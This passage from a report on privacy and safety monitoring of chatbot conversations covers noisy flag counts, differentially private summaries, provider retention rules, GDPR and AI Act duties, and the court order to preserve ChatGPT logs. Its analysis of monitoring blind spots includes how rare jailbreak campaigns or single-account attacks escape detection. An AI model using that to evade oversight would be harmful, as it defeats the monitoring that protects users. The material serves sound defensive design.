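| Daily counts, ε = 0.5 each | 0.5 | 14 | 15 |
| Daily counts, total ε = 0.5 | 0.017 | 424 | 0.5 |
| One monthly count, at most five flags per account | 0.5 | 14 | 0.5 |

The second plan gives every account strong protection, but its noise hides the rise of 300 flags. The third has little noise but arrives a month late. With more careful accounting, the noise grows only roughly with the square root of the number of releases, in exchange for a tiny chance that the guarantee fails. This reduces the noise modestly over a month and much more over a year.

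An operator can avoid much of this trade-off by running its alarms on exact counts that only a small team can see, and adding noise only to figures it shares more widely. The privacy budget then has to cover only occasional releases, such as a quarterly report or a warning to other companies, rather than a daily chart.

Noise is a bigger obstacle when no single party may hold the exact counts, such as when customers keep their own data. If 400 customers each added noise with a standard deviation of 14 before reporting to the provider, the noise in the total would have a standard deviation of about 280, so the rise of 300 would be only about one standard deviation. Cryptographic methods that reveal only the sum can reduce this noise, because each customer then needs to add only a small share of the noise required for the total.

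*Urania* (2025) applies differential privacy to the summaries themselves and claims to be the first such system for chatbot conversations. It clusters the conversations with a differentially private algorithm and uses noisy counts to select keywords for each cluster. A language model then writes the summary from the keywords alone. *Urania* also tests its privacy by trying to infer whether a given conversation was in the data. Annamalai and colleagues single it out for its formal guarantee, which Clio lacks.

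Differential privacy limits jailbreak detection in a way that better engineering can't fix. If no single account may noticeably change the output, an attack used by only one account can't appear in it. Differentially private summaries could help an operator follow a jailbreak that thousands of people have copied from a forum, but the safety team would have to find the first few uses in its own records.

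### How long providers keep conversations

The table compares the rules for business customers in late 2026. Its sources are Anthropic's documentation, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | 30 days | Up to 2 years |
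| Anthropic, the same models under EFS | In the customer's storage | Customer reviews them there |
| Anthropic, other models under Legacy ZDR | Not stored after the reply | Up to 2 years |
| Amazon Bedrock, Fable 5 and 5.1 | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days; AWS staff may review them |
| Amazon Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Not stored for abuse detection | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's own API under zero data retention | Not stored after the reply | Not stored, except images flagged as possible child abuse |

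Temporary exceptions let customers eligible for EFS use Fable models with zero data retention while they wait for EFS; on Bedrock, this lasts until December 31, 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that live classifiers still check this traffic. OpenAI's standard retention limit for its API in 2025 was 30 days, and Google's for the Gemini API was 55.

On Bedrock, AWS stores users' conversations and doesn't share them with the companies that built the models, so Anthropic can't read what its classifiers missed there, even for customers who haven't asked for zero data retention.

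In June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* allowed conversations to be stored for longer than 30 days if they were part of a safety investigation or the law required it. The current version allows longer storage whenever automated systems have flagged a conversation. If the example service kept all 5,000 of its daily flagged exchanges for two years, it would hold about 3.6 million, more than 98% of them harmless. False alarms therefore harm users' privacy as well as inconveniencing them. An operator could limit this harm by deleting a flagged exchange as soon as a second check clears it.

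Anthropic applies the two-year exception to zero data retention in general, which is hard to reconcile with its promise to keep no copies under EFS. A customer who depends on that promise should have the contract state whether the exception applies under EFS.

Companies disclose much less about scores. Anthropic keeps safety classifier results to enforce its usage policy, even for customers with zero data retention. Its 2025 consumer policy allowed it to keep flagged conversations for two years and their safety scores for seven. Keeping scores longer than text makes sense because scores reveal far less about the user, and an operator needs at least a year of them to recognise seasonal changes, such as those during exam periods.

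Keeping text for thirty days is long enough to read some attacks from the start, but not others. By the earlier estimate, a running total would take about 15 days to detect a campaign that makes up 0.01% of traffic. Investigators could still read its first exchanges, which they couldn't do under a seven-day rule. A campaign at 0.001% would take four years to detect, and no acceptable retention period would cover that. Splitting traffic into segments speeds up detection, so an operator doesn't have to keep the text as long.

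### European data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to these logs whenever they concern identifiable people. An operator that replaces account numbers with codes is still covered as long as it holds the key linking the two. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data may not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the people in it. An outside auditor who receives only the scores might therefore have lighter duties than the operator.

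Under Article 5's purpose limitation principle, the operator must collect data for a stated purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one, so a log collected to detect misuse isn't automatically available for advertising or product research. Data minimisation restricts the operator to the data that purpose requires, which favours storing numbers rather than text. The sampling plan described earlier has reviewers label about 9,500 exchanges a day, nearly all from innocent users, so the operator should be able to explain why a smaller sample wouldn't do. Concentrating the sample on high-scoring exchanges also helps with minimisation.

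The operator also needs a legal basis under Article 6. For safety monitoring, the most likely basis is legitimate interest, which requires that the monitoring is necessary and that users' interests don't outweigh the operator's. The operator can make a good case for logging scores, but a weaker one for keeping every conversation when a sample would be enough. Article 9 is harder to satisfy because it prohibits processing data about health, religion, sexual orientation and similar matters unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions. Users discuss all of these matters with chatbots, and the operator can't identify those conversations without having software scan the text.

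A business customer usually decides why the data is processed, and the AI company acts on the customer's instructions. If the AI company used the text to improve its own classifiers, it would be processing the text for its own purpose and would take on full legal responsibility for that use. This helps explain why regulated customers wanted a system in which Anthropic gives up that use, even though the classifiers improve more slowly as a result.

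### Logging and incident duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires some companies to keep records. Article 12 obliges the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to build in automatic logging, and Article 19 requires them to keep the logs for at least six months. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because someone could jailbreak it. Where the duty applies, the logs must record relevant events but generally don't have to include the full text of conversations. A company could therefore keep a log of scores, versions and actions for six months and delete the text after 30 days.

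Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The Act defines these incidents by their consequences, which include death, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure. A jailbreak that produces a dangerous answer doesn't meet the definition by itself, but it may if someone acts on the answer. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. A developer that had kept neither text nor scores would struggle to explain what its model had done in that time.

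### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can order a company to keep user conversations beyond their normal retention period. On May 13, 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers wanted evidence that the chatbot had reproduced their articles. The order applied even to conversations that users had deleted and to data that privacy laws would have required OpenAI to delete. OpenAI objected, but a district judge upheld the order in June, and the duty to keep new conversations lasted until September 26.

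The order affected ChatGPT's free and individual paid plans, its plan for small teams, and ordinary API customers. It didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored conversations of theirs to preserve. A rule to delete conversations after 30 days could not have given them that protection. Under EFS, a litigant might instead seek the conversations from the customer, which has the text and the keys. If a bank adopts EFS, the new archive would probably be subject to discovery in the bank's own lawsuits.

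Preserving conversations also led to their disclosure. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers had asked for the conversations to study copyright, a purpose no user had in mind. Removing names gave those users some protection, but the tests on Clio's descriptions showed that a person's age, symptoms and illness can remain after a system tries to remove identifying details.
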